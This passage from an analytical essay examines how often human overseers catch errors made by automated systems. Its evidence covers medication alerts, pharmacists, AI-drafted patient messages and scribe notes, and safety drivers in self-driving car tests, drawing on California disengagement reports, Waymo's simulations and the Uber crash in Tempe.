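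If prescribers always behaved like the students in this experiment, software would have to flag at least about 41% of dangerous orders for them to miss fewer than they would without it. At the 2018 hospital average of 65.7%, they would miss about 32% of dangerous orders, well below the 49% they would miss without software. But hospital software flagged only 36.1% of orders for drugs unsuited to the patient's diagnosis, and at that rate they would miss about 53%. Experienced doctors would probably miss fewer in every condition, so the exact threshold matters less than the possibility that software flagging too few dangerous orders is worse than none.

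### What overrides reveal

The students accepted most of the false alerts they saw, whereas practising clinicians override most alerts of any kind. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. These rates cover only alerts, not the orders that the software let through. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a 2026 review, reports that studies of hospital inpatients repeatedly find that clinicians override more than 90% of drug-allergy alerts.

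Experts, often pharmacists, assess whether clinicians are right to override alerts by reading the patients' charts and judging the overrides against criteria agreed in advance. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the experts considered between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The table shows five of the results. The last two columns show the override rate multiplied by the percentages from the experts' verdicts, assuming the overrides they read were typical.

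| Setting and type of alert | Override rate | Appropriate share of overrides | Appropriate overrides per 100 alerts | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 85 | 12 |
| Outpatients, kidney function | 78.2% | 29.4% | 23 | 55 |
| Intensive care, drug interactions | 91.9% | 82.0% | 75 | 17 |
| Primary care, drug interactions | 60.0% | 68.2% | 41 | 19 |
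| Intensive care, older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% | less than 1 | 2 |

In the two rows on kidney function, intensive care clinicians overrode more alerts than outpatient doctors did but dismissed far fewer valid warnings. More of their alerts were safe to override, at least 85 in 100, compared with at most 45 in 100 for outpatients, even if every alert the outpatient doctors accepted was false. A high override rate can therefore reflect good filtering of a noisy system, while the lower rate in outpatient care hid a serious loss of valid warnings. The intensive care clinicians still made 12 bad overrides per 100 alerts, which amounts to hundreds on a ward that produces thousands of alerts.

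The samples behind these figures are small and sometimes unusual. Experts read 289 overrides of outpatient kidney alerts, made by 35 prescribers. They also read 496 overrides of interaction alerts in primary care, all from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, according to *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*. An appropriate override also doesn't always mean that the alert was false. Two of the most common reasons clinicians gave for overriding were that the patient had tolerated the drug before and that they would monitor the patient. Clinicians who give the second reason accept that the danger is real, and their plan protects the patient only if somebody does the monitoring.

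Some of the alerts that clinicians accepted may also have been false. In the primary care study, they accepted 40 of every 100 interaction alerts. If half of those 40 were false, clinicians intercepted 41 of 61 false alerts, or 67%; if none were, they intercepted 100%. Doctors who appear to accept an alert may also still order the drug. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counts an alert as overridden if the doctor ordered the same drug for the same patient again within 48 hours, because many doctors who had apparently accepted an alert did so.

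### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for inappropriate overrides is alert fatigue, in which clinicians who receive too many alerts stop giving each one proper attention. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that two Saudi hospitals had 323 alerts for every 100 drugs that doctors ordered for inpatients. Clinicians overrode 95% of all alerts at the two hospitals, often without recording a reason.

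In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two possible causes of alert fatigue using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The causes were overload, where clinicians have too much information to sort through, and desensitisation, where an alert loses its effect as people get used to it. The records covered about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

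Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Both figures are relative, and they compare different clinicians, so they don't prove that sending any one clinician fewer reminders would raise acceptance. Acceptance did not vary with the number of patients a clinician saw. The researchers also did not find that clinicians became desensitised to new reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of the six new reminders, which was for flu vaccine, and many patients had probably received the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season.

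Overload fits these results better than desensitisation does, but not perfectly. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, when overload should have led them to accept fewer. Ancker and colleagues suspect that differences between patients explain this. Ignoring a repeated reminder may also be sensible if the clinician has already dealt with the matter, and nobody checked which refusals were appropriate. Timing could also matter, since the reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened the patient's record. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interviewee described opening charts "with a very specific goal" that had nothing to do with the alert.

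Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, too few to show much of a pattern, but the low rate limits how many useful warnings they could have caught. If at least 20 in every 1,000 alerts called for a change of prescription, clinicians missed at least half of those. Once they had overridden a drug alert for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%, but without expert review it is impossible to say which group was closer to the right rate.

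### Learned filters and language models

Removing false alerts should help if overload is the problem, and some hospitals now use machine learning to do this. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes MedAware, a system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel that produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's rule-based software. The alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many changes in prescriptions. If the last comparison is per alert, the total number of changes fell by about 92%, and whether patients were safer depends on what the missing changes would have been. In a study at two medical centres in Boston, reviewers found 79.7% of a sample of MedAware's alerts clinically valid, and the existing software would not have produced 68.2% of all MedAware's alerts. These results are good evidence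 of fewer false alerts and some new true ones, but they don't show how many dangerous orders passed without any warning.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that systems trained on clinicians' responses to alerts may perpetuate poor decisions. Experts judged about 70% of overrides of the outpatient kidney alerts inappropriate, so a filter that treated every override as proof of a false alert would learn to suppress many warnings that patients needed.

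Language models can review the whole prescription instead of filtering alerts. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), two junior pharmacists in Shanghai checked 213 past prescriptions, 62 of which senior colleagues had judged inappropriate. Unaided, the junior pharmacists found 34 of the 62. With flags from an open-weight model, they found 61 and took about half as long.

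Senior colleagues had judged every prescription, so the model's errors are all known. It flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions and 15 acceptable ones. The pharmacists overrode 11 of the 77 flags (14%). Ten of those overrides were right, so the pharmacists caught two-thirds of the model's errors. The other override dismissed a correct warning, so the total number of wrong verdicts fell from 15 to 6. But the model missed no inappropriate prescriptions, so the pharmacists never had to catch a missing alert, which was the harder task for Lyell's students. The sample also contained no significant drug interactions, and an unusually high share of its prescriptions, 29%, were inappropriate. Liu and colleagues estimate that if the share were 5%, only about 35% of the model's flags would be right.

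Ong and colleagues gave six pharmacists in Singapore harder cases and an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The pharmacists found 46% of the drug problems alone and 61% with the model, though the difference was not statistically significant. But they found 52% of the dosage problems alone and 43% with the model. Poor advice on doses may have led them to accept orders they would otherwise have questioned.

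False flags may also make pharmacists less willing to heed alerts. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which pharmacists checked filled pill bottles. Wrong AI outputs shifted their trust by an average of 15.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 3 points for correct ones.

### Pharmacists as a second check

In many hospitals a pharmacist reviews prescriptions after the doctor has signed them, and can still stop an error that both the software and the doctor let through. *Resolution rate of prescribing errors after advice from a specialised hospital pharmacist* covers 145,574 new or changed prescriptions. Pharmacy technicians held back 1,914 for a pharmacist, who found 448 errors. Of the 417 errors the researchers could follow up, 392 (94%) were corrected.

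That 94% covers only the errors that the pharmacists found. No pharmacist checked the other 143,660 prescriptions as part of this process. If only 0.3% of those contained an error, there would be another 431 errors, and the pharmacists would have found about half of the total. *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists* reports that pharmacists at a Chinese hospital stopped more than 500 errors in three months, 76 of them severe. It also gives no count of the errors they missed.

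*The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* compares two ways of checking prescriptions at a Chinese centre that prepares intravenous drugs. In both, pharmacists rechecked prescriptions that review software had already approved. They found 94 improper prescriptions among 39,798 under the usual arrangement and 400 among 39,810 under a new pharmacist-led one. If the two sets contained errors at about the same rate, the usual check caught less than a quarter of the improper prescriptions that the software had missed. The share could be even lower, because the pharmacist-led check may also have missed some.

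Finding the error is also not enough if the pharmacist can't change the order. *A new approach on assessing clinical pharmacists' impact on prescribing errors* reports that in a surgical intensive care unit, 14.1% of monitored drugs had a prescribing error before clinical pharmacists became involved, compared with 5.1% and 3.3% in two later phases. Physicians agreed to only about 80% of the pharmacists' interventions. Some of the improvement probably came from doctors learning to avoid the errors, so the fall in errors doesn't measure the share that pharmacists intercepted.

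## Clinicians signing messages and notes drafted by AI

Messages and notes drafted by AI usually get no second check after the clinician signs them and go straight to the patient or the medical record. By contrast, a pharmacist can stop a bad prescription after the doctor has signed it.

When a patient writes to the clinic through its online portal, a language model drafts a reply, and the clinician sends it, edits it, or discards it and writes another. For visit notes, an AI scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient. Speech-recognition software then turns the recording into a transcript, a language model turns the transcript into a draft note, and the clinician reviews and approves the draft (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026, *For the record*). To intercept an error, the clinician has to remove a false statement or add a missing fact before signing. Someone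 may still notice a remaining error later, but it is no one's job to look for it.

### Four flawed replies to patients

In April 2025, Biro and colleagues published the most direct test of this kind of review. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. In a simulation, each physician reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and edited them as needed before sending them.

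Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained errors. One had a typo in a drug name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

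Only 5 to 7 of the 20 physicians (25% to 35%) fixed each error, according to a digest by epocrates. Five caught the ketoacidosis. On average, each physician caught about one-third of the flawed drafts, and only one physician corrected all four.

Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft without edits. The other four to eight who missed the error in each draft changed something else in the message.

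Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Since 19 of the 20 had sent at least one error, at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent a flawed one. Their opinion was understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no such error. But physicians who don't know what they missed can't judge how well their review works, so a hospital that surveys its staff about safety will learn little about how often they catch errors.

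The experiment was small, with four errors and no real patients. As in the mammography experiment, the physicians had AI help with every case, so the experiment did not measure how many would have overlooked the ketoacidosis without it.

### Choosing which drafts to use

Clinicians in practice can also avoid an error by discarding drafts, and they discard most of them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York City used 19.4% of the drafts they received. Many of the messages whose drafts went unused never got a reply, so this figure is not an interception rate.

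In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used an AI checker to count the errors in 1,570 drafts written for real patients at Stanford. The 132 drafts that clinicians used had an average of 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 in the ones they discarded.

Clinicians discarded 92% of all drafts, and those drafts contained 989 of the 1,025 errors, or 96%. That rate overstates how well clinicians caught errors, because discarding the same number of drafts at random would have removed about 92% of them. The 132 drafts that clinicians chose contained 36 errors, compared with the 86 expected in 132 randomly chosen drafts, so their selection was clearly better than chance.

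In a sample of 100 messages, the checker found errors in only 36 drafts, while a physician found them in 57. Chen and colleagues counted errors in the drafts rather than in the replies clinicians sent, so editing may have removed some of the errors the checker found.

### Reviews that removed more errors

Physicians did better in an experiment at a hospital in Seoul. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) asked six emergency physicians to write discharge notes for 50 past cases, first by hand and then by editing AI drafts. An audit of the drafts found one fabricated item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one missed it.

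This is an interception rate of 83%, but for a single error. Even if the six physicians are typical, the 95% range is about 36% to almost 100%. They had also written up the same case by hand before an hour's break, so they knew it better than a doctor who sees only the draft.

Three independent physicians, who did not know which notes had been edited, rated the edited notes as more concise but slightly less correct and complete than the unedited drafts. Conciseness rose from 3.98 to 4.23 out of 5, while correctness fell from 4.45 to 4.38 and completeness from 4.34 to 4.23. The differences are small and the raters often disagreed about correctness, but an editor who removes an error, such as a fabricated splint, can also cut something useful.

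Human review had more success with older dictation software. O'Kane and colleagues write that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures are the percentages of notes with at least one such error in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 217 notes that doctors at two American health care organisations had dictated in 2016. Professional transcriptionists corrected the software's text first, and then physicians reviewed and signed it.

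| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition draft | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of errors by 91%, and the physicians then reduced the remaining errors by 49%. An AI scribe normally has no transcriptionist behind it, so the full drop from 63.6% to 7.8% is a poor guide to how well a signing doctor will do alone. But the 49% may understate the share a doctor would catch, because the transcriptionists had already removed the errors that were easiest to find.

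Some physicians evidently signed notes without reading them closely. Transcriptionists mark unintelligible words with question marks and a blank for the doctor to fill in. Of the 217 signed notes, 16 still contained these marks. In three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

### Why omissions are harder to find

A clinician can check a false statement by comparing the sentence on the screen with what happened. To find an omission, the clinician has to remember the missing fact unprompted and notice that it isn't in the note. The AI researcher Maxim Topaz, quoted in The Hospitalist, says AI scribes tend to "fill gaps with plausible-sounding language, which can mask omissions".

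A note that leaves out a patient's chest pain can read perfectly well, whereas many errors in dictated text are conspicuous. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "cereal high resolution anoscopy", where the doctor had said "serial". AI scribes sometimes make mistakes of this kind too. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that one turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care.

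Direct evidence that clinicians catch omissions less often than other errors is weaker than this reasoning suggests. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, the missed ketoacidosis had the lowest catch rate, but only two more physicians caught the error with the highest. At Stanford, failures to send a patient for more urgent care were 1.1 percentage points more common in the drafts that clinicians used, a difference of one or two errors at most. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues offers better support, though with different software, because students caught a smaller share of missing alerts than of false ones.

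Song and colleagues also found six omissions in their 50 drafts. They found the same items missing from 21 of 36 notes (58%) that the physicians had written by hand, and concluded that the missing details were probably unimportant. Physicians may also forget the same things a language model leaves out, in which case their review would be a weak protection against those omissions. Song and colleagues didn't report whether the physicians added the missing items when they edited the drafts.

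Omissions matter partly because they are common. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation in which 2 of 100 AI summaries contained fabricated information and 25 left something out. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports that scribes most often omit patients' social circumstances, normal findings and reported symptoms, and suggests that clinicians focus their review on those topics. But false statements are more often dangerous. O'Kane and colleagues report that 44% of fabricated sentences could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, compared with 16.7% of omissions.

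### Why the amount of editing is a poor measure

Hospitals can easily measure how much of a draft clinicians change. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* uses a typical method, which takes the smallest number of character changes needed to turn the draft into the final text and divides it by the length of the longer version. The result is a form of override rate, weighted by the length of each change.

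The length of an edit has little to do with its importance. Zhou and colleagues found a dictation error in which an extra "no" reversed the meaning of a sentence about a blocked bile duct. Deleting that word and the space after it would change 0.1% of a 3,000-character note. Rewriting ten correct paragraphs as bullet points would change far more of the text without catching any errors.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on both editing and errors in a pilot at the University of California, Davis. Physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted notes unedited, and the median note had 9% of its words changed. In a separate sample, physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts. If the two samples were similar, at least 53% of all notes were edited even though physicians would have had no concerns about the drafts.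 The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, but nothing suggests that the number of errors they caught differed as much.

Many edits do concern medical facts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edits and found that 40% involved tests, procedures or orders and 27.3% involved medication. One of their examples corrects "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg, which clearly catches an error. Another changes "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", which only makes a correct diagnosis more precise.

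Clinicians also add things the AI could not have known. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed 30,000 encounters from a commercial scribe and estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contain at least one clinical change that the AI's inputs don't support. For instance, a doctor may have felt a lump without mentioning it aloud. The draft is then accurate as a summary of the conversation but incomplete as a record of the visit, so whether the omission counts as an AI error depends on the standard used. An auditor has to choose one standard and apply it to both the errors clinicians fixed and the ones they missed.

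### Errors that nobody counts

In the Davis pilot, 31 volunteer physicians used the scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 but evaluated only 356 of the drafts, or 4.7%. Of those, they found omissions in 18%, fabricated information in 11.5%, and errors with the potential for serious harm in 5.3%.

If the other 7,189 drafts were similar, about 380 contained a potentially serious error, with a 95% range of roughly 250 to 590. Taylor and colleagues did not count how many errors remained after signing. That number could be close to zero if physicians read every draft carefully, or in the hundreds if they caught as few errors as the physicians in the messaging experiment.

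Evaluating more drafts in the same way would not have settled this, because the physicians were judging drafts of their own visits. Any error a physician failed to notice would have been missing from both the evaluation and the corrections. A physician who catches only half of all errors could therefore appear to catch every one. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* relies on the same kind of self-audit to assess safety.

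Independent reviewers avoid that problem but have to agree on what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and had AI models check the notes against the transcripts. They found at least one confirmed failure in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. When the researchers varied the reviewing standard on a sample of the notes, the share with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%. A clinician who fixes every serious error and ignores trivial ones would therefore have a high interception rate if only serious errors count, and a low one if trivial errors count too.

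Fox and colleagues audited notes that no clinician had edited or signed, so their figures describe the errors that reach the overseer. Guo and colleagues and Jeong and colleagues compared drafts with clinicians' final versions, but classified the changes without counting the errors that remained. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) likewise sorts 207 clinicians by how heavily they edit. Four accepted their drafts with almost no change, which could mean careless review or good drafts.

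Zhou and colleagues could count surviving errors because they compared each version of the note with the original recording. Hospitals could do the same with AI scribes, but only if they keep the recordings and note versions long enough. O'Kane and colleagues report that retention of recordings and transcripts varies by product, and that automatic deletion is preferred where appropriate.

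## Test drivers and California's disengagement reports

Self-driving test cars record what their sensors detect, so when a person takes over, the company can replay the moment and estimate what the car would have done otherwise. Clinicians' corrections to AI-drafted notes seldom leave such good evidence. From 2014 until the rules changed in April 2026, California also required companies to report every year how often someone took over from the software, so test drivers' work has a long public record.

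A test driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving car and takes control if something goes wrong. Test drivers are paid to do this, unlike private owners who use driver assistance. According to the *Final Statement of Reasons*, in which California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains its latest rules, they must monitor the surroundings, the vehicle's steering and braking, and the automated system's handling of the road. They must also be able to take over immediately. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists the qualifications the state set in 2018, including three years of driving experience and no offence of driving under the influence in the past ten years.

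### What companies had to report

A disengagement is a switch from automated to human driving, but California's legal definition was narrower, covering only cases where the technology failed or where safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Each company's annual report gave its test mileage and described the location, conditions and cause of its disengagements.

Companies drove more than 9 million test miles on California's public roads between December 2024 and November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026). Nearly half of those miles, 4.192 million, were driven without a test driver, according to the Assembly's paper. The driverless share was 12% a year earlier, based on the mileage in California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

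The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog published the latest figures for three robotaxi developers in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The last column is the mileage divided by the number of disengagements. For Waymo, that is 3,346,709 ÷ 174, or about 19,200 miles per disengagement.

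The differences were even larger in the first reports, which covered October 2014 to November 2015. Consumer Watchdog lists 625 disengagements in 935 miles for Bosch, or one every 1.5 miles. Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, had 341 in 424,331 miles, or one every 1,244 miles.

### What the count leaves out

Disengagement reports don't show how many errors test drivers stopped or how many they missed. In 2016, nine companies recorded 2,578 disengagements, none of which led to an accident, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. That count covers only the occasions when somebody took over. It might omit a crash in which the test driver failed to notice the danger, and it would omit a dangerous error that nobody noticed and that happened to cause no crash.

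Most disengagements also do not prevent any harm. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), the self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton explains that test drivers learn to take over whenever they feel at all uncomfortable, so they often do so unnecessarily. Software also disengages when a diagnostic check fails, in which case the system has detected its own problem and the driver only has to respond.

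The best evidence of how many takeovers are precautionary comes from *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), which covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. Computer replays suggested that more than 99.9% of disengagements would have ended without any contact if the operator had done nothing. The other 29 would have led to contact, which implies at least 29,000 disengagements, or about one every 210 miles. In California, Waymo had reported one every 11,000 miles for 2018. The places and years differ, but most of this fifty-fold gap is probably because Schwall and colleagues counted every disengagement, while California's rule covered only some.

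Companies therefore had to decide which takeovers to report, and even the DMV has described the requirement inconsistently. It wrote in its statement of reasons that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine ones, which is broader than the legal definition. Disengagement rates also depend on the route, because a driver has more reasons to take over on a busy city street than on an empty suburban one. The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, which could reflect worse software, harder roads or more cautious drivers.

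Even for one company on the same roads, a rise in miles per disengagement may mean that test drivers are catching a smaller share of errors, because a driver who stops paying attention takes over less often. Google's disengagements fell from 341 to 124 in a year while its mileage rose by half. Waymo (2017) presented this as a marked improvement in its technology, which is probably the main explanation for such a large drop.

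The reports also left out most of the largest fleet's driving. They did not cover driving under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service, or testing on private roads or in other states. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the Assembly's paper, while its latest disengagement report covered 3.3 million.

### Replaying the takeovers

Schwall and colleagues describe Waymo's replays, which are a form of counterfactual simulation. The simulator starts from the car's recorded position, speed and acceleration at the moment of takeover. It runs the driving software on the recorded sensor data to work out where the car would have gone. Waymo uses the software version that was in the car that day, because later versions reflect what engineers learned from the event.

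The simulator then checks whether the car's simulated path overlaps with the path that anyone else actually took. An overlap doesn't always mean the car would have crashed. Suppose the software starts braking for a pedestrian who doesn't intend to cross, and the operator takes over and keeps going, so the car behind doesn't have to slow down. In a simulation where the Waymo brakes, the car behind would still follow its recorded path and hit the Waymo, although a real driver would probably have braked too.

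When the car's path overlaps another person's in simulation, Waymo replaces that person's recorded movements with a model of how people avoid collisions. The model includes a delay before the person reacts and limits on how hard they can brake or steer. If the two still touch, the event counts as a simulated contact, and analysts estimate its severity from the speed and angle of impact.

Each replay covers only a few seconds and starts from a real situation, so it is more believable than an invented traffic scene. But the model produces a single response for each situation, whereas real people's reaction times vary. A small difference in reaction time can determine whether two cars collide. Schwall and colleagues call the results "informative, but not definitive".

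Google used the same general approach for its first California report. The figure usually quoted from that analysis is 13 simulated contacts among the 341 disengagements, or about 4%. Fortune (2016) reported 17 real accidents. These counts do not give a usable interception rate, though 13 of the 30 real and simulated events would be 43%, because Fortune does not make clear which miles the 17 accidents belong to and says Google was never at fault.

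### An interception rate from Waymo's data

The Phoenix data are better suited to the calculation because the real and simulated contacts come from the same operation. Waymo's cars were involved in 20 real contacts and, according to simulations, operators prevented another 27 by taking over. In two of the real contacts, the operator had taken over and made the impact milder. Schwall and colleagues classify those two by their simulated outcomes, so their totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated events.

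One of the real contacts happened during 65,000 extra miles that the cars drove with nobody at the wheel, which leaves 19 with an operator present. If every contact counts as an error, operators prevented 27 of 46, or 59%.

The types of event show what is wrong with this figure.

| Event | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 14 | 1 |
| Waymo hit a vehicle that cut in and braked | 0 | 1 |
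| Another vehicle failed to yield to the Waymo | 1 | 10 |
| Waymo turned right as a vehicle passed on that side | 0 | 4 |
| Another vehicle changed lanes into the Waymo | 1 | 7 |
| Waymo moved sideways in front of another vehicle | 0 | 2 |
| A vehicle came the wrong way down the Waymo's lane | 0 | 1 |
| A reversing vehicle hit the Waymo | 1 | 1 |
| A pedestrian or cyclist ran into the stationary Waymo | 1 | 2 |
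| Total | 18 | 29 |

In 14 of the 18 actual events, someone drove into the back of the Waymo, often while it was waiting in traffic. An operator can do little to prevent this. Excluding the 13 rear-end collisions that happened with an operator present raises the rate to 27 out of 33, or 82%.

But many of the remaining events were not AI errors either. The Waymo moved into or across another vehicle's path in only six, all of them in the simulated column. Operators prevented all but two of the 29 simulated events and made those two less severe, so they fully prevented between four and six of these six, or 67% to 100%. Counting all six as AI errors is also a matter of judgement, because the other drivers had often made mistakes too, such as speeding.

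Rear-end collisions can't simply be excluded as other people's fault, either. If a car brakes for no good reason and its driver fails to override it, the resulting collision is a missed AI error. The Assembly's paper describes a federal investigation of Cruise, another robotaxi company, after complaints that its cars braked too hard and were hit from behind. Cruise changed its software.

The simulated contacts are also uncertain. Waymo assumed that the wrong-way driver was too impaired or tired to react at all. If ten of the 27 prevented contacts would not have happened anyway, the basic rate falls from 59% to 47%. Waymo also built the models and keeps them private, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

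Driverless miles offer a possible check on the simulations, which imply that without operators, Waymo's cars would have had a contact about every 133,000 miles. At that rate, the 65,000 driverless miles should have produced about half a contact, and they produced one. A single event is far too little evidence to confirm or refute the simulations.

Test drivers took over more than 1,000 times for each contact they prevented. They can be this cautious because a driver who takes over unnecessarily usually just drives the car safely for a while. Such takeovers resemble false overrides, except that what the driver does instead is rarely wrong. A doctor who rejected AI advice as readily would turn many correct diagnoses into wrong ones.

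### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and video from an inward-facing camera. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

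| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but never classifies her as a pedestrian | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back its response for a second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks back at the road |
| About 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
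| 0.02 | | Begins to steer |

The operator had a clear view of the woman throughout, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The operator's phone account streamed a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone.

Nineteen minutes before the crash, the software warned the test driver that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. This shows that she could respond to a warning, which is much easier than noticing an error without one, but in a disengagement log it would look like good supervision. Her last-moment steering also switched the car to manual control, so a simple count of takeovers could even include the fatal crash.

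The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's weak oversight of its operators. Uber originally put two people in each test car. In autumn 2017 it cut this to one, who had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. Managers rarely checked the camera footage unless somebody reported a problem. In the checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash, although she had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode.

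Uber also relied on the operator to intervene in emergencies. When its software detected an emergency that normal braking could not prevent, it did not brake hard. The company had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

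### Safety monitors in Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with safety monitors in the cars. For almost a year, it redacted the descriptions in the crash reports it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, but it released them in May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* covers crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, all of which happened with a monitor present.

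*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) attributes eight of the crashes to third parties and two to people driving the car remotely. In the remaining seven, the automated system was driving when the car touched something. One of those began with a dog running into the road and another with a punctured tyre. In the other five, the car hit a metal chain, a trailer hitch, a parked tow truck, an electrical pole or a kerb, at speeds between 1 and 18 mph. These five look like AI errors that the monitor failed to stop.

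Tesla's crash reports don't include the collisions that monitors prevented. For every five reported collisions, the monitors' interception rate would be 50% if they prevented five similar ones and 95% if they prevented 95. California's reports, by contrast, listed takeovers but not the errors that drivers missed.

It is also unclear how much the monitors could do. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that monitors were behind the wheel in the two crashes with remote drivers. Both monitors asked for remote help when the car needed it, instead of driving. In the first crash, the car was standing still before the remote operator drove it up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, so the human intervention caused the crash.

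Three more crashes with remote operators have since become public. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, counts five such crashes in 36 robotaxi reports and notes that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. Tesla files these reports only after a crash, so the data exclude any takeovers that ended safely. Remote operators may have moved hundreds of other cars without trouble.

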